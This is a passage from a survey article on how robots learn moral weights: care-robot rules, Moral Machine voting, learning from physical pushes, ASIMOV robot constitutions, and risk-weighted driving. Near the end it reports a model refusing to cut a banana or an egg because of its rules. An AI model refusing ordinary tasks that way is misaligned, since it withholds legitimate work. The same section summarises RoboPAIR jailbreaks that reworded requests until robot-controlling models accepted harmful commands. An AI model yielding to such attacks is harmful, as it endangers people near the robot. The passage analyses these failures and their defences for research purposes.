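| Antibiotic: accept refusal | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Difference** | **2** | **2** | **−3** |
| Vitamin: remind again | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Vitamin: accept refusal | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **2** | **−3** |

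If the ethicists would remind the patient about the antibiotic but not the vitamin, the learner searches for a rule about the differences that matches both judgments. "Remind again if the harm difference is at least 1" matches both, but so does "at least 2", and the learner could choose between them only with more cases.

The Andersons' program learned from their own cases that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A doctor can read this rule and object to it, and the robot can cite it when someone asks for a reason. By contrast, Knoks and Slavkovik complain that an agent trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback can justify its choices only by pointing out that they maximised the reward.

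The rule still doesn't contain a precise moral weight. Two actions can differ by at most 4 on autonomy on this scale, so, leaving benefit aside, a weighted sum that counted harm five times as heavily as autonomy would always agree with the rule. So would one that counted it 500 times as heavily. Like the nurse's detours, the ethicists' verdicts don't determine an exact weight.

The Andersons programmed the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. A doctor or other overseer tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do, how much good it should do, and how quickly the harm would build up or the benefit disappear. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each action fulfils or violates its duties. It reminds the patient once the principle favours doing so, and e-mails the overseer only if the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable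 benefit. The ethicists set the priorities, but the overseer's estimates determine when they apply, so doubling the estimated harm could bring a reminder forward without any change in anyone's moral views.

The Andersons also imagine a more capable care robot, EthEl, whose duties include looking after itself. EthEl leaves its charging corner when its battery is full, because its duty to help residents then takes priority, and returns when the battery is low and nobody needs anything. This puts a physical constraint, battery charge, on the same scale as moral duties, although the Andersons present this example only as a typical day for a future robot.

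They would not let a machine make its own decisions in situations where ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice, and draw a comparison with the debate over active and passive euthanasia. If a reminder robot stayed silent because ethicists disagreed, it would in effect side with those who would accept the patient's refusal.

### Searching for the weights of reasons

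GenEth's scores are coarse, and the Andersons' method needs someone to remove contradictory verdicts before it can learn. Alcaraz and colleagues allow finer weights and tolerate contradictions. They start from a common philosophical view that reasons for and against an action have different weights, and that other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel them.

In their example, a woman has promised her mother that she will eat a piece of cake, but her hungry niece is sitting next to her. The promise counts 2 towards eating it, and her own pleasure another 2. The niece's hunger counts 3 towards giving it away and the niece's pleasure 2, but the niece stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 against rewarding her. Eating the cake wins 4 to 2. Then the mother releases the woman from her promise, which cancels that reason, and the niece's regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Giving the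 cake away now wins 4 to 2.

Alcaraz and colleagues learn the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with ten candidate lists of weights, all set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. It scores each list by how many training cases it gets right, keeps the best lists, makes new ones by joining parts of two others, and replaces a few weights at random. It repeats these steps for 100 generations.

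No people took part in the tests. A program generated a network of considerations with known weights and used it to produce 500 cases. The search learned from 200 of the cases, without access to the weights, and then predicted which actions were permissible in the other 300. Its predictions were right at least 90 per cent of the time on average with 50 considerations, and more than 80 per cent of the time with 100. Accuracy hardly changed when each training case had a 40 per cent chance of receiving a random verdict.

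Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that much of the accuracy came from telling the program which considerations bore on which actions. To test this, they gave every consideration the same weight instead of searching for the best ones. This got 62 to 73 per cent of cases right, depending on how the model combined the weights. They attribute about 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but their tables suggest only 22 to 28.

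The tests also measure the accuracy of the verdicts rather than the weights, so a list of weights could score well even if several were wrong. The random verdicts make the tests easier than real human errors would, because people often share mistakes.

### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Far more people have made moral judgments through the Moral Machine, a website where users choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that can make such choices automatically.

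They describe each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of these count the victims of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The others give the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. Each voter has a list of weights, β, one for each number, and the score of an outcome is the weighted sum. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

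P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if x leads by 1, it is 84 per cent. The system finds the weights that make each voter's answers most probable, averages the weights across all voters, and picks the outcome with the highest score under the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that plurality, Borda count and the other usual voting rules would all accept that outcome as a winner. The proof applies to a single model that summarises all the voters, and averaging has already removed most of the disagreement between them. The result therefore may not mean that the choice of voting rule is unimportant.

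In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model matched the result of a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. The averaging therefore loses little information from the individual models, but this agreement doesn't show that those models represented the voters accurately.

The models of individual voters may not be accurate. The average voter answered about 14 questions, too few to determine 23 weights, so many different sets of weights would usually fit one person's answers perfectly. In a simulation with 20 features and known preferences, the system found the right winner only 74.6 per cent of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 88.2 per cent after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. They also cite later work that treats voters' weights as draws from a common distribution, so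 that everyone's answers help to fit each person's model, which made predictions of individual answers more accurate.

### How three people's weights become one

Averaging also involves a moral choice, which is easier to see with fewer people. In the earlier example of the two hospital routes, the robot goes through the ward if waking one patient is judged less bad than adding 30 minutes to the delivery, and otherwise takes the service corridor. Suppose a porter judges waking a patient to be as bad as 10 extra minutes, a nurse 20 and a patient 300.

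| Way of combining the answers | Combined weight, in minutes | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 | Service corridor |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) | 39 | Service corridor |
| Median | 20 | Ward |
| Mean of the inverse weights, converted back | 19.6 | Ward |
| Majority vote on the route | None | Ward |

The fourth row uses the same opinions as the first, but expresses them as the number of woken patients one minute is worth: 0.1, 0.05 and 0.0033. Their mean is about 0.051, or one patient for every 19.6 minutes. The change of units alone reduces the weight from 110 to 19.6 and sends the robot through the ward.

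The voting model has a less obvious version of this problem, because the size of a voter's β depends on how consistently they answer. Suppose the porter's β subtracts 0.2 points per minute and 2 per woken patient, the nurse's subtracts 0.2 and 4, and the patient's subtracts 0.02 and 6, which gives the same ratios of 10, 20 and 300. The averages are 0.14 and 4, so the combined weight is about 29 minutes per woken patient. The service corridor takes three minutes longer than the ward but avoids a one-in-ten chance of waking someone, so at that weight the robot goes through the ward. For the patient, the corridor scores 0.1 × 6 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.54 points higher, and the model predicts that she would choose it in about seven answers out of ten. If she answered more consistently, her β might be ten times larger, at 0.2 and 60. Her trade-off between sleep and speed would be unchanged, but the combined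 weight would rise to 110 minutes. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they have thought harder about the question.

Respondents can also exaggerate. If the patient's real figure were 50, the mean would be about 27 and the robot would use the ward, but she could make it go round by claiming 300. The median would be 20 either way. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses this problem in the Moral Machine system, using two groups of voters who report their preferences strategically. Whenever their strategies reach a standard kind of equilibrium, the majority group gets its way in every case. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the paper finds other fundamental faults in that method.

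*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps the voters' models separate and lets them vote on a series of decisions. In its Moral Machine test, models of whole countries vote on 100 decisions with 100 options each. The aim is to share influence fairly over the series, so a minority that loses one vote can win another. On the ward, the patient might get the quiet route one night in three. This works well for a robot that makes the same delivery every night, but less well for a one-off decision.

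### Whether the answers can be trusted

Asking the same question again later is a simple way to test a moral judgment. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that Moral Machine users may be poorly informed or may answer too quickly, which could make their answers inconsistent, but their evaluation doesn't include repeated questions. Their model does predict how often answers should change. When one outcome scores 1 point higher than the other, a user prefers it 84 per cent of the time, so two answers to the same question should differ about 27 per cent of the time. The model treats every change as random noise, so it can't distinguish a user who has reconsidered from one who clicked the wrong button.

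More careful respondents give better data. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and many answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

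An accuracy of 90 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how consistently people answer the same question. Someone who gives their usual answer nine times in ten will contradict themselves on 18 per cent of repeated questions, and no model could predict more than 90 per cent of their answers. If people always give the same answer, the remaining 10 per cent are the model's errors.

Accurate predictions also don't show that a model has captured how people decide. If the nurse who takes detours is following a rule about sleeping patients, a weighted sum could predict nearly all her answers about ordinary trips. Only questions about unusually long detours would reveal the difference. Noothigattu and colleagues chose a weighted sum partly because it let them fit a model for each voter, and they say a richer model would need new methods.

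Researchers can easily read too much into such weights. In a kidney allocation study by Freedman and colleagues, which Noothigattu and colleagues discuss, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient. If 90 per cent of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the method gives the two types weights of 9 and 1. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. Everyone in the 90 per cent may have only a slight preference.

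The size of the weights matters because the system adds them up. A plan that treats patients with weights of 9 and 1 scores 10, and beats a plan that treats two patients with weights of 4 each, which scores 8. The system uses the weights only to break ties between plans that match the largest possible number of patients with kidneys. This is a sensible use of uncertain weights, because an error can change who receives a kidney but not how many people do.

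Answers about imagined cases may also fail to predict how people react to a real robot. The PR2 could carry out the respondents' favourite behaviour, but that doesn't show that people at a lift would accept it. When a robot on a screen politely asks whether someone is in a hurry, nobody is delayed. A nurse who hears the question at every lift during a twelve-hour shift might rank the behaviours differently.

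### Whose judgments, and about which cases

A great advantage of judgments over demonstrations is that people can disapprove of things they often do. Night porters who let doors bang may well agree that they shouldn't, so their answers could correct what a robot would learn from recordings of their work. People can also judge a bad trip from a description, so nobody has to stage one.

Keats describes an alternative that shows why explicit verdicts help. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, trained a system on crowdsourced stories about going to the pharmacy. It learned to queue, hand over the prescription and pay. It also worked out that it could steal the medicine when the need was urgent and it had too little money. Keats sees this as a human-like ability to break rules for a higher purpose. Pharmacists might see it as theft, and a quick survey of them would show whether they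 do.

Combining many people's moral views might also produce a system that is morally better than any one of them, because their personal errors would cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues quote this argument from Conitzer and colleagues. However, errors that most people share would remain. *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?*, a blog post from the REINS research project on responsible intelligent systems, warns that learners copy and probably magnify the biases of those who provide the examples. It also rejects the idea that morality is simply what a huge set of moral examples has in common.

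*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar objection to the Moral Machine system. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that the system can make "credible" decisions, but a credible decision isn't necessarily ethical. They start from the fact that ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing. They propose adding ethical and legal principles over time and using the vote only where those principles don't settle the matter. This is a reasonable division, but somebody still has to decide when a principle is settled enough to overrule the voters.

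Researchers also have to decide whom to ask. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that sorts pills with an older person and one that plays a game with a child. The ordinary adults gave their own ethical choices, while the experts applied formal approaches to ethics, so any difference between the groups could come from what they were asked as much as from their expertise. It isn't obvious which answers would be the better training signal for a home robot.

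The choice of features matters as much as the choice of people to survey. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help decide who lives, and note that the Moral Machine leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* points out that leaving out race and ethnicity is also an ethical choice. Most people would probably approve of that omission, but it means the designers excluded some possible preferences before anyone voted.

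Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports a later Open Roboethics poll of more than 320 people, whose answers depended on who owned the robot. The lift survey could not reveal such an effect because it never mentioned ownership, though people might well treat a hospital's robot differently from a courier company's. Adding ownership would double the twelve scenes to 24, and ten such yes-or-no details would produce 12,288. Nobody could rank behaviours for all of them, so researchers would have to ask about a sample and fit weights to the answers, which brings back the assumptions about how the weights combine.

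## Experiments on physical robots

People in the lift survey ranked a robot's options from a description. Someone standing next to a real robot can instead push it as soon as it does something wrong, without explaining the mistake.

### Learning from a push

Engineers have traditionally treated a person's push on a robot as a disturbance. A robot arm under impedance control, a common method, gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argued that a push also gives the robot information about what it should be doing. If someone presses the arm down while it carries a mug, it was probably carrying the mug too high and should keep it lower for the rest of the trip.

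Their robot scores each possible path by a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height above the table or its distance from a person. A push lasts only a moment, so the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wants. It then adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

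Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot adds up the mug's height at ten points along each path and gets 6 metres for the planned path and 4.5 metres for the bent one. If the weight on height starts at 0 and α is 0.2, the new weight is 0.2 × (4.5 − 6) = −0.3. Each metre of height now lowers a path's score by 0.3 points, so the robot plans a lower path. The weight on distance from the person stays the same if both paths are equally far from the person.

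This rule resembles the multiplier update. Bajcsy and colleagues derive it by assuming that people are exponentially more likely to intend paths that score well on their true weights, and that those weights are probably close to the robot's current estimate. The constant α represents how far from the estimate they might be. Designers choose α before anyone touches the robot, and if they doubled it, the same push would produce a weight of −0.6.

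People can correct for a badly chosen α by pushing the robot again or pushing it the other way. But they have no reason to continue once the path looks right, so the final weight is only one of many that would have satisfied them. If the mug is already as low as the table allows, weights of −0.6 and −60 produce the same path. The nurse's detours were likewise consistent with many different weights.

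Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, tested the method on a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup to a goal in about 15 seconds. It tilted the cup in one task, held it too high above the table in another and moved it over a laptop in the third. Participants corrected each mistake twice with the learning method and twice with ordinary impedance control.

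When the robot arm learned, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm came closer to the correct behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three differences). The average score for how well the robot understood what participants wanted rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Participants didn't find the robot any more predictable, and one said that a hard push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

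The study is good evidence that people can pass on a preference to a robot by touch. It doesn't show that a robot would learn participants' own preferences, because the researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand. The robot's inference was also easy, because in each task it considered only its speed and one other feature, which was always the one that needed correcting.

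### Pushes about something the robot doesn't measure

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tested what happens when the robot's model lacks the relevant feature. In one task, the arm held a cup at the wrong angle and participants turned it upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. Turning the cup also moves the arm slightly up or down, so the older method treated each push as a preference about height, and the arm began to oscillate.

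The same mistake could lead a robot to treat an intangible constraint, such as privacy, as a physical one. Suppose a nurse pushes a delivery robot away from an open door because a patient inside is undressing. If the robot has features only for travel time and clearance from walls, it will learn that she prefers wide turns. It will then take wide turns throughout the hospital but still film through open doors when it can pass them at a distance.

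Bobu and colleagues' remedy is for the robot to estimate how well its features explain a push. The estimate compares the actual push, *u*, with the weakest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, *u\**:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here *k* is the number of directions in which a person can push and λ is the weight on human effort. Suppose *k* is 2 and λ is 1, and somebody pushes almost straight down with a force of 5 newtons when a perfectly aimed push of 4.9 newtons would have lowered the cup as far. Then β is 1/(25 − 24), or about 1. If they push mostly sideways with the same force, and 1 newton straight down would have been enough, β is 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04, so they were probably not trying to lower the cup.

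The robot then scales down what it learns. If it estimates only a 10 per cent chance that a push was about height, it changes the weight by roughly −0.03 instead of −0.3. Bobu and colleagues worked out how β relates to that chance using earlier recordings in which they had told people what to correct.

This β has the same role as the consistency parameter in the nurse example, but here the robot estimates the value, which researchers had to assume in that example. A low value suggests that the feature list is missing something, but it could also mean that the person pushes in a way the model doesn't account for. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these two causes.

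Twelve people compared the methods on four tasks. The methods performed about equally well when the robot had the relevant feature. When it didn't, the new method kept the arm significantly closer to the correct behaviour, and participants reported less unintended learning. They didn't rate it as better at understanding them or at completing the task. This is consistent with the method's design, which only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, so a robot using it at the open door would mostly ignore the nurse.

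It can also fail when features are correlated. In another test, twelve people guided the arm by hand to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, but distance from the body wasn't a feature on the robot's list. When they stood in one place, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. When they stood somewhere else, some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of those paths the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Longer feature lists make this more likely, because something on the list will usually fit. Privacy is especially prone to this problem, since a robot that keeps away from open doors also keeps away from door frames and the people coming through them.

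These experiments are now several years old. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, extended the approach to reduce unintended learning from imprecise pushes. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) aimed to combine three kinds of feedback. According to the paper, earlier combinations needed either advance information about the tasks or trial-and-error learning, neither of which suits a robot that must respond while somebody is holding its arm. Much of the field has since turned to models trained on text and images, which don't need a person to list the features.

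### Norms from text

A vision-language-action model typically starts with a network already trained on large amounts of text and images, which is then trained on recordings of robot movements. Because the text includes writing about manners and harm, the network can connect a scene to a norm such as privacy without anyone defining a "privacy" feature. That connection may or may not still affect the robot's movements after the second stage of training.

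Developers can also add norms deliberately, for example by training a model further on labelled examples. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, describes this kind of training for Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about physical scenes. On yes-or-no questions about safety, the model performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, so it is hard to tell how much the extra training added.

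The other option is to give the robot written rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a set of these rules a constitution and put it before each request to the model. They generated both the rules and the test questions automatically, because staging dangerous scenes would put real people at risk.

A vision-language model takes a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks and suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator then draws the changed scene. The vision-language model generates several contexts for the new picture and, for each one, writes instructions with good, bad or neutral consequences, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. From a picture of a chainsaw on a table, it produced the rule "I shall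 never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

A second set of questions came from 338,265 injuries that American hospitals reported in 2023, and a third came from ethical dilemmas, some of them based on science fiction. The resulting collection, ASIMOV, contains about 2.9 million instructions. People judged only 1,140 of them, and the moral content of the rest comes from a language model.

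The rules in the best constitutions went through two further steps. In the first, a program added a rule only if it caused no ethical conflict and the constitution didn't already cover it. In the second, a language model looked for a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, and amended the rule to handle it. The paper illustrates this with Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. A robot surgeon that took the law literally would refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

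This amendment turns a hard constraint into a trade-off, but it sets no penalty and doesn't specify how much harm from the operation is acceptable for a given chance of saving the patient. Sermanet and colleagues observe that the rules tend to become quite general and wordy after ten rounds of amendment. More general rules leave more of the weighing to the model that interprets them.

Intangible constraints raise the same difficulty. One generated constitution of 64 rules requires the robot to respect people's privacy and property, speak politely, obtain consent before performing any action, follow instructions carefully and put other people's well-being ahead of its own goals. For the robot carrying antibiotics past open doors at night, one person's well-being conflicts with another's privacy, and the constitution doesn't rank them. The model will still act, and its choice will reflect relative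 weights for well-being and privacy that nobody specified.

### What the scores measure

To test a constitution, Sermanet and colleagues showed a model a scene and an instruction, and asked whether the instruction violated the rules. They counted the answer as correct if it matched people's judgment of whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second, "adversary" mode, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. All results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

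| Rules | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result is the 84.3 per cent in the last row, compared with 58.6 per cent with no rules. Most of that gap comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, nearly 300,000 characters of rules improved the score by about 4 percentage points, and even that comparison is uneven because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was desirable.

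The constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal mode. With about 1,140 human labels, chance could shift that score by roughly 2 points in either direction, so the longest constitution may be no better than those three words in normal mode. Sermanet and colleagues also compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so the winner's lead is probably partly due to luck. Long, specific rules do seem to help when something has corrupted the model's judgment, because a rule such as "Do not leave the fenced area" keeps its meaning even when the model's values are inverted.

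So most of the performance in normal mode comes from norms the model had already learned from its training data. Sermanet and colleagues still see good reasons to write the rules down, because people can read and edit them and because a small model running on the robot may know less than a large one. They don't recommend any single constitution. For example, one of their generated rules forbids touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes, but they think a healthcare institution might want a similar rule.

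In a live demonstration over video, the model correctly objected to using a knife on someone's hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because a rule protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers regard the objection to cutting the banana as a failure of common sense, but they are less sure about the egg, since some people think it wrong to use animals for food.

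### Later versions of the benchmark

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025 with harder questions about physical safety. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. Each image came with a physical limit of a particular robot, and the model had to point to the objects that the robot could safely handle. For example, one robot could lift 10 kg with each arm and needed both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg.

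GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were less reliable at judging whether an action would increase or reduce the risk, with a top score of 74 per cent. Accuracy at recognising the danger was also lower for video than for text, by 40 points in GPT-5 and 27 points in Claude Opus 4.1. In the pointing task, the models' answers broke the stated limit between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the time, most often when the limit applied to the robot's gripper.

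Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. If a child is falling, an error of that size could make the intervention useless. The smaller, faster models that a robot could run on board generally scored lower. All the models did better with more computation for reasoning, but a robot in motion can't always wait for it. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about the limits of a robot's body, and these models respected those limits better than all the general-purpose models did.

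These scores describe models from 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, reports that the Gemini Robotics 2 release of 30 July 2026 introduced a further component called ASIMOV-Agentic. It calls such tests necessary but insufficient, because they don't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site. This is a serious gap for a hospital, where a robot's permission to enter a ward at night depends on the ward.

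ASIMOV-2.0 also moved away from intangible constraints. The first version covered undesirable instructions, which could include rude or intrusive behaviour, while the second covers injuries and the limits of a robot's body. Jindal and colleagues narrowed it further by discarding written scenarios on which raters had low consensus, videos with less than 60 per cent agreement, and images on which fewer than 80 per cent of raters agreed that an object broke the limit. This filtering is sensible for testing whether a cup is too heavy, but on moral questions it would remove exactly the cases in which people weigh competing goods differently.

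### From answers to movements

Both versions of ASIMOV score a model's answers, and the closest either comes to testing movement is having the model point at a pixel. But a robot can answer correctly and still act badly. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) describes the steps from an intended safety requirement to a physical outcome. In between, the robot represents the requirement in some form, gathers evidence about the scene and selects an action. Passing a check at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

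Tsai and colleagues' main example is a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot could recognise both objects, know that it shouldn't break glass and keep its arm well clear of the pitcher, yet pull the pitcher off the table. Tsai and colleagues ran no trials of their own, but they collect results from researchers who measured what robots did.

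In one set of physical experiments, a semantic filter restricted a robot arm's movements differently depending on whether it carried a dry sponge or a cup of water. It also stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, CORE, the navigation system that works out limits from camera images, failed only when it misread the situation or put a boundary in the wrong place. None of its failures came from crossing a correct boundary. This suggests that enforcing a limit is now easier than identifying it, at least when the system can draw the limit as a region on the floor, which it cannot do for a promise.

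Another experiment measured the trade-off between stopping quickly and not spilling. An arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller ignored the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. If the arm had been slowing down evenly from 1 metre per second, the extra 0.14 seconds would have carried it about 7 centimetres further. That distance matters if somebody's hand is in the way, and how much weight to give it against a wet floor is a moral question.

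Developers can also train a model's movements directly by penalising unsafe behaviour, as in the multiplier method described earlier. Tsai and colleagues conclude that this can reduce the behaviour designers have chosen to penalise, but that the evidence is specific to the chosen objective, training experience and test conditions. To train a model to respect a limit such as privacy, developers would first have to define a penalty for violating it.

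People can also use language to talk a robot into causing harm. Sermanet and colleagues describe RoboPAIR, an earlier series of attacks in which an adversary kept rewording requests to language models that controlled robots. Every model targeted accepted harmful commands. As a defence, Sermanet and colleagues had a second model check each command against camera images before the robot carried it out. This model caught the harmful command in five of seven driving scenes, and in all seven after they asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the scene was real.

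Seven scenes is a small sample, and the defence works only if the images show the harm. Sermanet and colleagues point out that no constitution can help a robot whose only information is what its user types. Such a robot might accept a request to deliver a cake with no way to detect that the package is a bomb. Even a perfect camera would not show whether people had consented to being filmed.

Tsai and colleagues raise a related objection to placing rules ahead of a request. Chatbots usually distinguish between instructions from developers and instructions from users, but most vision-language-action models have no protected place for rules that a user can't override. If a homeowner bans the robot from a bedroom and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, the model receives both instructions as ordinary text. Tsai and colleagues propose separate inputs for the task and the protection,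 along with a record of who may change the protection. The robot then wouldn't have to learn whose rule applies. This would also help with privacy, although they set aside privacy and wider social harms unless these lead to physical harm.

Tests in action are similarly scarce for robots that mainly talk to people. *How Should I Pick a Foundation Model for My Robot?* (Nichols, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) lists five things that a model for a social robot should do well and reviews existing tests of each. Written benchmarks cover all five to some extent, but the paper reports tests on a particular robot only for conversation and user safety. It reports none for whether the robot suits its audience, such as children or patients, although much of courtesy depends on this.

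Trials with people are expensive, so Nichols and colleagues suggest first narrowing down the candidate models with written tests and then with simulated conversations judged by other language models. They warn that such judges favour their own output and that simulations can make a model look more socially competent than it is. Robots also need to respond quickly, because people usually reply to one another within about 200 milliseconds and notice a robot's delay after at most a second. Many published scores, however, depend on the model reasoning at length before it answers.

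Tsai and colleagues propose a physical test that would suit some intangible constraints better than the experiments above. A robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and another task interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later somebody asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The experimenters keep the final scene the same and vary only whether the robot finished cleaning the cloth, then measure how much paint ends up on a piece of white fabric. Experimenters could test a promise in the same way in a hospital. In half the runs, the robot would tell a patient at ten o'clock that it will bring water before midnight, and in the other half it would say nothing. At a quarter to twelve, the experimenters would record whether it turns towards the patient's room or its dock.

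## Automated vehicles and the weighing of risk

Automated vehicles have a larger public record than any other kind of robot. The robot-arm experiments involved ten or twelve people at a time. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had passed 100 million miles of driving by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025). Regulators investigate when these vehicles break traffic rules, and they publish many of the documents.

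Most of that record describes what vehicles did but not why. Some research planners are easier to examine because their designers wrote down the moral weights.

### Three ways to count risk

A car that gives a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic, which moves risk from the cyclist to the car's passenger. Such choices are far more common than the dilemmas in the Moral Machine. For each possible path, the car's planning software can estimate how likely a collision is and how badly it would hurt each person involved. Multiplying the two gives that person's risk.

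Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car called EthicAR with a cost that has three parts:

cost = ω₁ × average risk + ω₂ × inequality of risk + ω₃ × greatest harm

Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The greatest harm is the severity of the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The example below uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, replaces the third part with the greatest risk.

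| | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 0.01 | 0.04 | |
| Risk to a cyclist | 0.05 | 0.03 | |
| Average risk | 0.03 | 0.035 | A |
| Inequality | 0.04 | 0.01 | B |
| Greatest risk | 0.05 | 0.04 | B |

With a weight of 1 on the average and *w* on each of the other two parts, the costs are

path A: 0.03 + *w*(0.04 + 0.05) = 0.03 + 0.09*w*
path B: 0.035 + *w*(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.035 + 0.05*w*

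and the choice flips from A to B at *w* = 0.125.

Li and Okhrin set all three weights to 3.33. Equal weights correspond to a *w* of 1, which favours B by a wide margin. A designer who cared mainly about total injury might set *w* to 0.1 and get A. Both designers could truthfully say that their car takes fairness into account. The choice of measure also affects the result. If the third part were the greatest harm, and the worst possible injury were equally severe on both paths, that part would cancel out and the choice would flip at a *w* of about 0.167.

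Equal weights can also lead to a choice that few people would defend. Suppose path B is blocked and the only alternative to A is path C, where both people face a risk of 0.05. Path C gives the passenger five times the risk of A and leaves the cyclist's risk unchanged. The car still chooses C, because removing the inequality brings the cost to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for A. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In this example, with any *w* between 0.125 and 0.5, the car would prefer B to A without preferring C to A.

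### What EthicAR learned

EthicAR learned its policy and the Lagrange multiplier on the ethical cost through the constrained training described earlier. Li and Okhrin chose the three weights, the limit on the total cost and the reward for ordinary driving themselves, and took the harm formula from earlier work. The reward gives 25 points for reaching the destination and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for driving off the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. These penalties alone would not favor leaving the road over hitting a pedestrian.

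Li and Okhrin trained the car in a simulator on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Dangerous moments were rare, so the algorithm replayed them more often than ordinary ones. They then tested the car on 75 new scenes against a "selfish" version, which limited only the risk to the car itself, and a version trained on the driving reward alone.

| Training | Cost limit | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
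|---|---|---|---|
| Driving reward only | None | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
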